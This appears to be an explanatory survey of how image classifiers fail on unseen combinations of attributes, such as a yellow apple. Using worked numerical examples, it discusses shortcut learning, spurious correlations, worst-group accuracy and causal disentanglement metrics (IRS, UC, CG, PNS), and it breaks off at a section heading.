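# Learning causally disentangled representations to recognise unseen combinations of colour and fruit type

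## What is hard about recognising a yellow apple?

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "apple" or "banana". It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it is usually accurate on new pictures that resemble them. It is much less reliable when familiar properties appear in new combinations. Suppose every apple in the training photographs is red, every yellow fruit is a banana, and the test picture shows a yellow apple. A person who knows apples and the colour yellow can recognise it easily, but the classifier tends to output "banana" because yellow always went with that label in training.

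One proposed remedy is a causally disentangled representation. A network should represent the type of fruit separately from its colour, so that changing the colour would not affect the representation of the type.

Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020), in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, give a similar example. If all the cauliflowers in training are white, a network that learns correlations will associate cauliflowers with white and may fail to recognise a purple one. In the opening example of *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), a model is trained on yellow apples and green bananas, then tested on a green apple. The error also occurs in practice. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, found that CLIP, a large pretrained image-and-text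 model, was 81.02% accurate on ordinary fruit photographs but 51.25% accurate on oddly coloured ones.

### From image to label

To a computer, a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network classifier has two parts. The first, usually much larger, turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers, z = h(x), called the representation. The second, the final classifier, computes a label, g(z), from the representation alone. If a number in z goes up both for yellow things and for long curved things, the final classifier cannot use that number to determine which of the two is in the picture.

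Ordinary training adjusts both parts together so as to make the average error on the N training images as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, g(h(xᵢ)))

Here yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, and L is the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Training this way is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Colour and shape do not appear in the formula, so any way of getting the labels right counts equally.

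A photograph of a fruit depends on the fruit's type, shape and colour, the lighting, and the camera. These are the generative factors of the image. An attribute is a generative factor that somebody has labelled using a fixed list of values. The fruit example has two attributes, fruit type (apple, banana) and colour (red, green, yellow). Lighting also affects the photograph, but nobody labelled it, so it is a generative factor but not an attribute.

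A combination assigns one value to each attribute, as in (apple, yellow). The two lists allow 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. The support of a dataset is the set of combinations that occur in at least one of its photographs.

Colour is a spurious attribute here because it predicts the class in training but does not determine it. (If the task were to name the colour, fruit type would be the spurious attribute in the same photographs.) *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces such attributes largely to selection bias in how people put the dataset together. Atzmon and colleagues give the example of swans. European swans are white and Australian ones are black, so a collector who works only in Europe will gather data in which "white" and "swan" always go together. Neither causes the other, and the link comes from the place of collection, a common influence that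 statisticians call a confounder.

### Three training sets

How hard it is to recognise a yellow apple depends on what else the training photographs contain. Three small training sets, with made-up round numbers, cover the main cases.

**Set A** has red apples and yellow bananas, 1,000 images in all.

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 500 | empty | **empty** |
| Banana | empty | empty | 500 |

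**Set B** is Set A plus green apples and green bananas, 2,000 images in all.

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 500 | 500 | **empty** |
| Banana | empty | 500 | 500 |

**Set C** is Set A plus a few yellow apples, 1,010 images in all.

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 500 | empty | **10** |
| Banana | empty | empty | 500 |

Now take two rules that a classifier might end up with. One goes by colour: red means apple, yellow means banana. The other goes by shape: round means apple, long means banana. On Set A both rules are right 1,000 times out of 1,000, so the training error gives no reason to pick one over the other. (In practice ordinary training leans towards whichever feature is easier to learn, as Ye and colleagues note, and with fruit that is likely to be colour.)

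Set C only barely separates the rules, because the colour rule gets the ten yellow apples wrong but is still right on 99.0% of the images. A classifier that used only colour would do much worse on Set B, where it would have to guess on the 1,000 green images and would get about 75% of the whole set right. But a rule that uses shape for green fruit and colour for all other fruit fits Set B perfectly, and it labels a yellow apple a banana. So a classifier can make no mistakes on Set A or Set B and still get every yellow apple wrong.

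Given Set A, the classifier is arguably not wrong. If every apple so far was red, "apple" could mean "red fruit", and nothing in the images rules this out. Atzmon and colleagues set aside the question of what makes a cauliflower a cauliflower and accept human observers' answer. That seems reasonable for fruit, but it means that some of the information the classifier needs comes from outside the training photographs.

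### Rare, absent and never seen

People often confuse three test conditions. In the first, the test combination is rare in training. Set C has few yellow apples, but the network can learn from the ten it contains. In the second, the combination is absent from training, although both of its values are familiar. Sets A and B contain plenty of apples and plenty of yellow things, but no yellow apples. In the third, one of the values is new, as with a blue apple, since no training set contains anything blue.

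The condition depends on both the test image and the training set. A green apple is an ordinary test image after training on Set B, but it is a case of a new value after training on Set A, because Set A contains no green fruit.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines the absent case exactly and calls it compositional shift. The definition requires, first, that each combination produce the same distribution of images in training and in test, so a yellow apple photographed for the test looks like any other yellow apple. Second, the test must include combinations that were absent from training, but every individual value in them must have occurred there. In Set A, the values that occurred in training are {apple, banana} and {red, yellow}. They make four combinations, of which training covered two, so a compositional shift may introduce the yellow apple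 and the red banana. A blue or green apple falls outside the definition.

Other taxonomies divide distribution shifts differently, and can use the same word for different cases. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, list three shifts. In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in training but independent in the test. In low-data drift, some value of an attribute is much rarer in training than in the test. In unseen data shift, a value has probability zero in training, such as p_train(colour = blue) = 0, and a positive probability in the test. Set C, with its ten yellow apples, is a spurious correlation rather than low-data drift, because half its images are yellow and only the combination of yellow and apple is rare. Set A is the extreme case of the same correlation, and the taxonomy has no separate name for it.

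*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists four types, one of which, attribute generalization, covers attributes with no training data. That wording suggests the blue apple, whose colour never appears in training. However, the formula requires the attribute to have zero probability *given the class*, which is also true of yellow given apple in Set A. The same ambiguity arises with real data. The paper puts NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes and 6 attribute values, under attribute generalization, and the dataset's smallest group has no training images. Yet according to Mahajan and colleagues, every attribute value in NICO++ occurs in training and only some combinations are missing, as with the yellow apple.

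*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) distinguishes more clearly between unseen combinations and unseen values. Its "composition" test withholds only combinations, so a network trained on small hearts and large squares is tested on large hearts and small squares. Its other two tests withhold values, either from inside the range seen in training (interpolation) or from beyond it (extrapolation). Recognising an orange apple after training on Set A would be interpolation, if hue is treated as a scale running from red through orange to yellow.

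Camposampiero and colleagues order the conditions by a number c, which is roughly how many attribute values a test image is guaranteed to share with its nearest training image. With two attributes, c = 0 covers new values, c = 1 covers the yellow apple after training on Set A or Set B, and c = 2 means that training included the exact combination.

| | Yellow apple, Set C | Yellow apple, Set A or B | Blue apple |
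|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | outside the definition, since training included the combination | compositional shift | outside the definition, since blue is a new value |
| Wiles and colleagues | spurious correlation | spurious correlation, at its limit | unseen data shift |
| Yang and colleagues | spurious correlations | attribute generalization by the formula, unclear by the wording | attribute generalization |
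| Schott and colleagues | not covered | composition | extrapolation |
| Camposampiero and colleagues | in-distribution (c = 2) | compositional (c = 1) | extrapolation (c = 0) |

Camposampiero and colleagues report that no model generalised properly to attribute values that were never labels in training. But their main score counts an answer as correct only if every attribute is right, and a network that never had "blue" as a label can hardly output it. The score therefore doesn't show whether the network could still recognise a blue apple as an apple, which is closer to the question Wiles and colleagues ask.

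### Measuring the failure

Average accuracy can hide all of this. Suppose we test a classifier trained on Set C with 100 images of each combination in that set.

| Combination | Share of Set C | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 49.5% | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| Yellow banana | 49.5% | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| Yellow apple | 1.0% | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The classifier gets nine in ten yellow apples wrong. Guessing between two labels would get only five in ten wrong, so the classifier has learned something false about yellow apples. Its average accuracy is still 98.1% if yellow apples are as rare in use as they were in training, so most people would call it a good classifier.

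The usual way to expose this is to report worst-group accuracy. A group is a pair of class and spurious attribute, such as (apple, yellow), and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy within any group, here 10%. The average accuracy changes with the proportion of test images in each group (it would be 69.3% if the groups had equal weight), but the worst-group accuracy does not. It does depend on which groups are in the test. Without the yellow apples, the same classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 99%. Yang and colleagues describe the measure as the field's gold standard, though they also found that improving it can worsen other measures, such as worst-case precision.

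Two benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, dominate this literature. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) put both into their current form. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity portraits, and gender is the spurious attribute. Ordinary training reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

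Researchers still use both datasets, for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), but each contains examples of every combination. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 56 waterbirds on land, and 1,387 blond men compared with 22,880 blond women. These hard cases are rare, like the yellow apples in Set C, and a method that handles them well may still fail on Set A.

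Mahajan and colleagues tested this by removing one group from the training and validation images, leaving the test images unchanged, and repeating this for each group. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 62.3% with every group present to an average of 43.0% with one missing. It fell much further, from 87.3% to 42.3%, with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains a model to reduce the error of its worst group. The larger drop makes sense because group DRO gives more weight to images from groups with high error, and a missing group has no images to weight.

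## Why does ordinary training rely on colour?

A classifier does best on Set A by relying on colour, as a small example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a network reduces each photograph to two readings. The shape reading x_s averages +1 for apples and −1 for bananas, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The colour reading x_c averages +1 for red fruit and −1 for yellow fruit, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The colour reading is less noisy, which is plausible for photographs because a banana seen end-on looks round but still looks yellow.

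The best classifier adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier "apple" is than "banana". For a reading x with mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and noise of standard deviation σ, the formula for the bell curve gives

((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2σ² = 2x/σ²

So shape contributes 2x_s and colour contributes 8x_c. If the noise in the two readings is independent, the contributions add up. Set A has as many apples as bananas, so nothing else enters:

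log-odds of apple = 2x_s + 8x_c

The classifier outputs "apple" when the total is positive. A typical yellow apple has x_s = +1 and x_c = −1, so its total is 2 − 8 = −6, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 1 in 400 that it is an apple. With that colour reading, the shape reading would have to exceed 4 for the classifier to output "apple", which is three standard deviations above the average for apples.

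Over all yellow apples, the total averages −6 with a standard deviation of √(4 + 16) ≈ 4.47, so it is positive for only 9.0% of them. The same calculation gives the other accuracies.

| Rule | Red apples and yellow bananas | Yellow apples |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings, 2x_s + 8x_c | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Colour only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Shape only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Ignoring colour therefore costs 14.6 percentage points on ordinary fruit. To see when that is worth paying, let q be the share of test fruit that is unusually coloured (yellow apples or red bananas). The two rules do equally well when

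0.987(1 − q) + 0.090q = 0.841

which gives q ≈ 0.16. Ignoring colour pays only if more than about 16% of the test fruit is unusually coloured. In Set A the share is zero, so a method that minimises error on Set A will use colour.

Researchers call this shortcut learning: a network picks up a rule that works on data like its training set but fails on harder tests.

### When shape is just as reliable

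The classifier in the example relies more on colour because the colour reading is less noisy. If both readings had a standard deviation of 1, the best log-odds would be 2x_s + 2x_c, and the classifier would get half of the yellow apples right. Real networks often give colour far more than equal weight.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this with small pictures of simple shapes. In training, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, as colour and shape do in Set A. The test pictures covered every combination, and the researchers counted how often a network's answer matched each cue. They tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, ten times each. For all three, the answer matched the colour nearly 100% of the time. For the fully connected network and the transformer, it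 matched the other cues about a third of the time, as expected by chance with three labels. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size rather than shape.

In the same year, *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test built from coloured, textured digits, with the digit as the "shape". The researchers trained ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, to name the digit when each digit had its own hue. On digits with swapped hues, its accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from random guessing, because it always classified by hue. However, when each digit had its own texture instead, the network mostly learned the digit. Position in the image overrode every other factor. The researchers warn that which factor dominates depends on the values they chose for each one.

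One explanation is that rules based on colour are simpler. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to find the smallest that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 failed to learn orientation to that standard. They also took networks that already classified by shape, shifted their parameters at random and trained them again. The larger the shift, the more the networks switched to colour, whereas networks that started with colour kept using it. This suggests that far more parameter settings produce a colour rule than a shape rule, so training is more likely to end at a colour rule. The evidence is fairly thin, because parameter counts are a rough measure of simplicity and the comparison covers four cues in pictures with four plain colours. Shadows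 and highlights probably make colour harder to read from a photograph of a fruit than from these pictures.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their main experiment, which resembles the two readings above, they generated two noisy features, embedded them in a list of 100 numbers, and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier. This comparison matters because even the best classifier makes some use of a shortcut, as the fruit example shows.

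The networks relied on the more available feature more than was optimal. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured that feature even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and purely linear ones had little. ResNet18 showed the same bias on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, relying too much on the larger object. In fruit, colour is probably more available than shape, since nearly every pixel of a banana shows that it is yellow, while the evidence about its shape lies mostly along the outline.

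A theorem in the same paper describes how the two properties trade off. Let a be the factor that multiplies a feature in the input, and μ the distance of each class from the midpoint on that feature. In an idealised two-layer network with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If two features are equally predictive, the output is therefore more sensitive to the more available one. In a linear network, a makes no difference. The proof relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias without usefully estimating its size.

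### Colour in ordinary photographs

More recent work suggests that networks trained on varied photographs depend on colour much less. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from photographs of 16 everyday categories. ResNet50, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, but only 28% when the researchers cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Most networks trained on medical images, however, lost a lot of accuracy without colour. So how much a network relies on colour depends on its training data. This fits the fruit example, because many everyday objects come in several colours.

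Still, a greyscale photograph only removes the colour information, whereas a yellow apple has a colour that points to the wrong answer. If a greyscale image has a colour reading of exactly 0, the rule 2x_s + 8x_c uses shape alone and is right 84.1% of the time, which is 85% of its usual accuracy. The same rule classifies 91% of yellow apples as bananas.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction: tests with conflicting cues measure which cue dominates when they disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. These tests can also mislead. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the standard benchmark has 1,280 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Its score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct shape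 or texture answers. A network that correctly named 10 shapes and 5 textures, and got every other image wrong, would have a "shape bias" of 67%.

### What a few exceptions change

The yellow apples in Set C contradict the colour rule. How much such exceptions help depends on how many there are and whether the network can fit them some other way.

In the best case, a network needs only a small share of exceptions to stop relying on colour. When Eulig and colleagues broke the link between digit and hue in 5% of the training images, ResNet18's accuracy on the mismatched digits rose from 0% to 98%. But that 5% was about 2,190 images, and set C has only ten exceptions. Colour is still such good evidence in set C that even the best rule for its proportions would get only about 23% of yellow apples right from the two readings.

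A large network can also memorise ten images. Each photograph has its own details, such as a leaf or a scratch, and the network can attach the label "apple" to those details while it classifies everything else by colour. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their artificial data had a reliable feature, a stronger spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and, in some runs, noise unique to each example. Without the noise, the network learned the spurious feature first, then had to shift to the reliable one to get the exceptions right, and it did well on new examples. With the noise, it used the noise to fit the exceptions, so the training error reached zero and nothing pushed the network towards the reliable feature. The researchers also proved that, with enough noise dimensions, a linear model's predictions on new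 examples almost always follow the spurious feature.

A network could use colour and memorise the exceptions, or use shape and memorise whatever shape gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that large models tend towards the solution with the fewest examples to memorise. On Set C, the colour rule 2x_s + 8x_c leaves about 22 images to memorise (about 13 ordinary fruits and 9 yellow apples), while the shape rule leaves about 160 of the 1,010.

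They tested this on CelebA, the portraits in which gender predicts hair colour, and gave the rare groups extra weight in training. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. The largest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. In simulations, making the network larger did not raise the worst-group error when the groups were equally large. Without the extra weight, as in ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

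Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that, in an idealised network, the part of the error that belongs to a given feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is larger for features of the bigger groups in the data. The network therefore learns those features faster. If λ were four times as large for colour as for shape, 56% of the shape part would remain when the colour part had fallen to 10%. They also show that the bigger groups' features can still have more influence after training, even with a penalty on overconfident outputs that other researchers had proposed as a remedy.

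Memorisation is only part of what goes wrong in practice. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its accuracy on landbirds over water was 47.8% on the training images and 35.7% on the test images, compared with 97.3% and 97.0% on landbirds over land. Switching off at most three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 points in the rare groups and by about 2 in the common ones, which suggests that a few channels stored many of the exceptions. But the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds over water even in training, so it had not memorised most of them.

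Set B adds new combinations, the green apples and green bananas, rather than exceptions. Eulig and colleagues tried this as well, with three values for each factor. When ResNet18 had to name an object's size and hue was the shortcut, accuracy on the unseen combinations was 1% with three combinations in training and 53% with six. For some other pairs of factors, such as shape and position, the shortcut persisted even with six. They also tested whether seeing some classes in several hues helps a network recognise another class in new hues, much as a child who has seen cars in many colours would recognise a red school bus. Two digits appeared in two hues each and the third digit in only one. Accuracy on the third digit in new hues rose very little: for shape, the average gain was 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.

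### Is the shape information lost?

A network that classifies fruit by colour may still have computed the shape. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, put a texture pattern over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the pattern matched the class. They trained only a final classifier on fixed representations, mostly from pretrained networks. On photographs with a pattern that didn't match the class, accuracy averaged 56.9% when the pattern had matched at chance level in training, 44.9% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 11.4% when it had always matched. The same representations were used in every condition, so they still contained usable information about the object when the pattern always matched, but the classifier made little use of it.

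But that information may be hard to separate from the shortcut. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used images that join a photograph of an object, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit that is at most correlated with it. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The photograph accounted for 95.6% of the effect when the digits had been unrelated to the label in training, and for 69.9% when they had been correlated with it. In the network trained with correlated digits, many of the numbers passed to the final classifier responded to both halves. If the classifier uses such a number to recognise the object, the digit can also affect its answer.

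## What makes a representation causally disentangled?

In a causally disentangled representation, each dimension responds to only one generative factor. When Chew and Wang trained a network on objects paired with correlated digits, many dimensions of its representation responded to both the object and the digit.

This is hard to test in Set A because fruit type and colour always change together, so a number that responds to one also seems to respond to the other. Researchers therefore ask what would happen to the number if somebody changed only the colour.

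### The causal graph

Suppose that the photographs in Set A come from two market stalls. One sells a red variety of apple, and the other sells ripe bananas. The stall determines both the type of the fruit and its colour, and each of these affects the photograph:

stall → fruit type → image

stall → colour → image

An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, with everything else held fixed. No arrow connects fruit type and colour. They are correlated only because both depend on the stall, which makes the stall a confounder. A real dataset may have many confounders, such as the season or the photographer's country.

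Now suppose somebody sprays every fruit yellow before photographing it. This is the intervention do(colour = yellow). The stall no longer affects the colour, so the arrow from stall to colour disappears, but the stall still determines the type. Two formulas, each a sum over the fruit types t, show the difference between finding yellow fruit and making fruit yellow:

p(image | colour = yellow) = Σ p(image | t, yellow) · p(t | yellow)

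p(image | do(colour = yellow)) = Σ p(image | t, yellow) · p(t)

The first formula weights each type by its share of the yellow fruit, and the second by its share of all the fruit.

| | Apples among the yellow fruit | Apples after do(colour = yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0% | 50% |
| Set B | 0% | 50% |
| Set C | 2.0% | 50.5% |

The shape reading x_s from the earlier example, which averages +1 for apples and −1 for bananas, can look like a response to colour even though colour has no effect on it. In Set A it averages +1 for red fruit and −1 for yellow fruit, but if somebody sprays all the fruit red, or all of it yellow, the average is 0 either way.

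Evaluating the second formula requires knowing what yellow apples look like. Set C has ten photographs of them, and Sets A and B have none. The intervention still has a clear meaning for those two sets, but their photographs alone do not determine its result.

### A definition and a score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned this kind of graph into a general definition. They call a causal process disentangled if it has the form

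C ← N_C

Gᵢ ← fᵢ(the confounders that affect Gᵢ, Nᵢ)

X ← g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X)

Here C stands for the confounders, G₁ to G_K for the generative factors and X for the image. The N terms are independent random noise. The factors may be correlated through C, but none causes another, so intervening on one doesn't change the others. Their own example is a set of objects from a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in certain colours.

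This definition is about how images come about, and a network can still represent a disentangled process badly. For the representation, Suter and colleagues ask that the part that captures one factor should not change when somebody intervenes on the others. Their interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how close a network comes. To score a number z as a code for fruit type:

1. Set the type to apple, leave the colour to vary as usual, and take the average of z.
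2. Set the colour as well, and measure how far the average moves. Keep the largest movement that any colour causes.
3. Do the same for bananas, and average the results over the types. Call this E(type fixed, colour changed).
4. Divide by E(nothing fixed, everything changed), the largest movement that any combination causes from the overall average.

IRS = 1 − E(type fixed, colour changed) / E(nothing fixed, everything changed)

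A score of 1 means that colour never moves the number, and 0 means no robustness to colour.

The log-odds rule in the earlier example was z = 2x_s + 8x_c. On average, z is 10 for red apples, −6 for yellow apples, 6 for red bananas and −10 for yellow bananas. If red and yellow are the only colours and are equally common, apples average 2 and bananas average −2. Setting the colour moves either average by 8. The overall average is 0, and the largest movement from it is 10, so the score is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2.

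| Number | IRS as a code for fruit type | IRS as a code for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shape reading, x_s | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour reading, x_c | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds, 2x_s + 8x_c | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suter and colleagues give each number the best score it reaches for any factor. For the log-odds, this is a respectable 0.8, but it measures how well they capture colour, and the classifier uses them to decide the fruit type. The score is therefore only useful together with the name of the factor.

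Because the IRS measures the worst case, it can reveal weaknesses that averages hide. Suter and colleagues tested five kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE) on images of simple shapes that varied in size, orientation and position. A VAE consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a few numbers, and a generator network, which rebuilds the image from them. One learned number followed size almost perfectly and ranked in the top 18% and top 33% on two older measures of disentanglement. Its IRS was in the bottom 4%, because changing the position or orientation could still change the number a lot.

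### What happens to the scores on Set A

The IRS has a serious weakness when each shape comes in only one colour. Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, made 432 images in which cylinders were always red, cones green and cubes blue, which is Set A with three classes. They trained four kinds of VAE on these images, and all four had an IRS of 0.99. But when the researchers varied one network's numbers by hand, shape and colour changed together.

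The way Suter and colleagues estimate the score from data probably explains this. Their procedure compares the different colours among all images with the same shape. If every cylinder is red, it can only compare red cylinders with each other, so it measures almost no movement and the score is close to 1.

Reddy and colleagues proposed two other metrics. The first, unconfoundedness (UC), checks whether different factors use different numbers. If Z_I is the set of numbers that captures one factor and Z_J the set that captures another, then

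UC = 1 − the average over pairs of factors of |Z_I ∩ Z_J| / |Z_I ∪ Z_J|

The fraction is the count of numbers the two factors share divided by the count of all the numbers they use. If fruit type uses numbers 1 and 2 and colour uses number 3, UC is 1. If colour uses 2 and 3 instead, the factors share one of the three numbers, so the fraction is 1/3 and UC is 0.67.

The second metric, counterfactual generativeness (CG), tests the generator. Take a yellow banana, change only the numbers assigned to colour, generate a new image, and record how much a separate classifier's probability of "yellow" changes. Then go back to the original, change all the other numbers instead, and record the change in the same probability. Ideally the first change is 1 and the second is 0. CG is the absolute difference between the two, averaged over images and factors. If the changes were 0.9 and 0.6, the score for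 this image would be only 0.3. (Since the difference is absolute, 0 and 1 would also give a perfect score, so the metric depends on having assigned the numbers to the right factors.)

On the images with one colour per shape, UC was 0.00 for all four networks and CG was at most 0.04. Even a perfect network would get a UC of 0 on these images. Reddy and colleagues use the IRS to work out which numbers belong to which factor, but the shape labels and the colour labels sort the images into the same three groups, so any such procedure gives both factors the same numbers. The UC scores therefore don't support their conclusion that their metrics detect the failure that the IRS misses.

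So we cannot use Set A to tell whether a network trained on it is disentangled. The test images have to include yellow apples or red bananas, even if the training images do not.

Reddy and colleagues built CANDLE, a dataset of 12,546 computer-rendered images with less extreme confounding. Each image shows one of five simple solids in one of five colours against one of 16 realistic backgrounds, and the size, rotation and lighting also vary. They deliberately left out some combinations, such as yellow objects on the bridge, where the background's warm colours would hide them. None of the nine methods they tested scored above 0.28 on either metric. But the networks also had trouble reconstructing small objects against detailed backgrounds, so confounding only partly explains the low scores.

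Suter and colleagues provided a cleaner comparison by using simple shapes with and without added confounding. In the confounded version, squares were always small and at the top left, and hearts were always large and at the bottom right. With one number per factor, UC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for one VAE and from 0.90 to 0.86 for another, but rose from 0.40 to 0.80 for a third, which was trained with some labels. Confounding clearly affects UC, but these results are too inconsistent to determine by how much.

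### Why independence is the wrong test

Many early disentanglement methods tried to make the numbers in a representation statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. This works if the factors themselves are independent. In Set A the factors are not independent, so requiring independence rules out the representation we want.

A perfect code for fruit type is +1 for every apple and −1 for every banana, whatever their colour. In Set A, this code also predicts colour perfectly. The mutual information between the code and colour, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other, is 1 bit in Set A, 0.93 bits in Set C and 0.5 bits in Set B. It would be 0 bits if they were independent. In Set A, a number can have no information about colour only if it also has none about fruit type.

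*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) makes the same point with fruit. If part of a representation encodes the shape of a banana, the colour is most likely yellow, possibly green, and rarely red. If another part encodes yellow, the fruit is probably a banana or a lemon and almost certainly not a strawberry. This is true however well the network separates shape from colour.

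Their alternative is to ask what the code reveals about colour once the type is already known:

I(Z_type; colour | type) = 0

Here I is mutual information. The perfect code passes because it is the same for every apple, so it cannot help anyone guess an apple's colour. Almudévar and Ortega combine this property with three others into two requirements. A code for fruit type should be minimal, containing nothing about the photograph except the type, and sufficient, containing everything the photograph reveals about the type.

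This clearly improves on independence, but it still only concerns combinations that occur. In Set A every apple is red, so once the type is known there is nothing left to learn about colour, and a pure colour code passes as a code for fruit type. That code fails in Set B because it differs between red and green apples. But the rule that uses shape for green fruit and colour for the rest still passes, because its output is the same for every apple in Set B and the same for every banana. This rule would fail under the intervention do(colour = yellow), which produces yellow apples that the rule labels as bananas.

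Sufficiency can also conflict with disentanglement. In a photograph of a banana seen end-on, the colour is better evidence of the type than the outline is. A code that contains everything the photograph reveals about the type would have to use the colour, so changing the colour would change the code.

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) replace independence with a weaker condition on the support. If no feature causes another, and every combination has some chance of occurring, then the values that one feature can take should not depend on the values of the others. Yellow apples can be arbitrarily rare, as long as they exist. None of the three training sets meets this condition, since even Set C has no red bananas.

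### What determines the label?

The definitions so far separate fruit type from colour, but they don't determine which of them a classifier should use. To settle this, Wang and Jordan consider where labels come from. In a typical dataset, people look at each image and write down what they see, so the image causes the label. A feature of the image is non-spurious if adding it would be enough to produce the label.

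They measure this with three probabilities that go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let Y be the label, and let Y(feature) be the label that people would give if somebody made the feature present. For the label "apple":

- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an image that lacks it, and that people do not call an apple, makes them call it an apple.
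- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing the feature from an image that has it, and that people call an apple, makes them stop.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the label responds both ways, P(Y(feature) = apple and Y(no feature) ≠ apple).

Suppose that people label fruit purely by shape, and that apples and bananas each come in red and yellow equally often. Painting a yellow banana red does not change its label to "apple", so red has a PS of 0 for that label. Making the banana round does change its label to "apple", so round has a PS of 1.

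| Feature | PS | PN | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and round | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last row shows why sufficiency is not enough. "Red and round" always produces the label "apple", although the colour contributes nothing. We can remove this feature from a red apple by changing the colour, the shape or both. If these three options are equally likely, the label changes in two of them, which gives the PN of 2/3. A representation that captures only roundness scores higher because it leaves out the colour.

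PNS is hard to compute, because nobody can observe the same image both with and without a feature. Wang and Jordan therefore use a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(apple | do(feature)) − P(apple | do(no feature))

For red, the bound is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. In Set A, the same difference without the interventions is P(apple | red) − P(apple | yellow) = 1 − 0 = 1, and only this second difference is available in ordinary training.

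These probabilities depend on the set of images. Wang and Jordan give the example of photographs without a visible dog's face. The face is necessary for the label "dog" if most of these photographs show no dog at all, but not if most show a dog looking away, because people still label those "dog". Similarly, if the only alternative to a red apple is a yellow banana, as in Set A, the PN of "red and round" rises from 2/3 to 1, and we can no longer tell from it that colour is redundant. Wang and Jordan also warn that a feature with a high score may not predict well on a different population.

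### Is colour really spurious?

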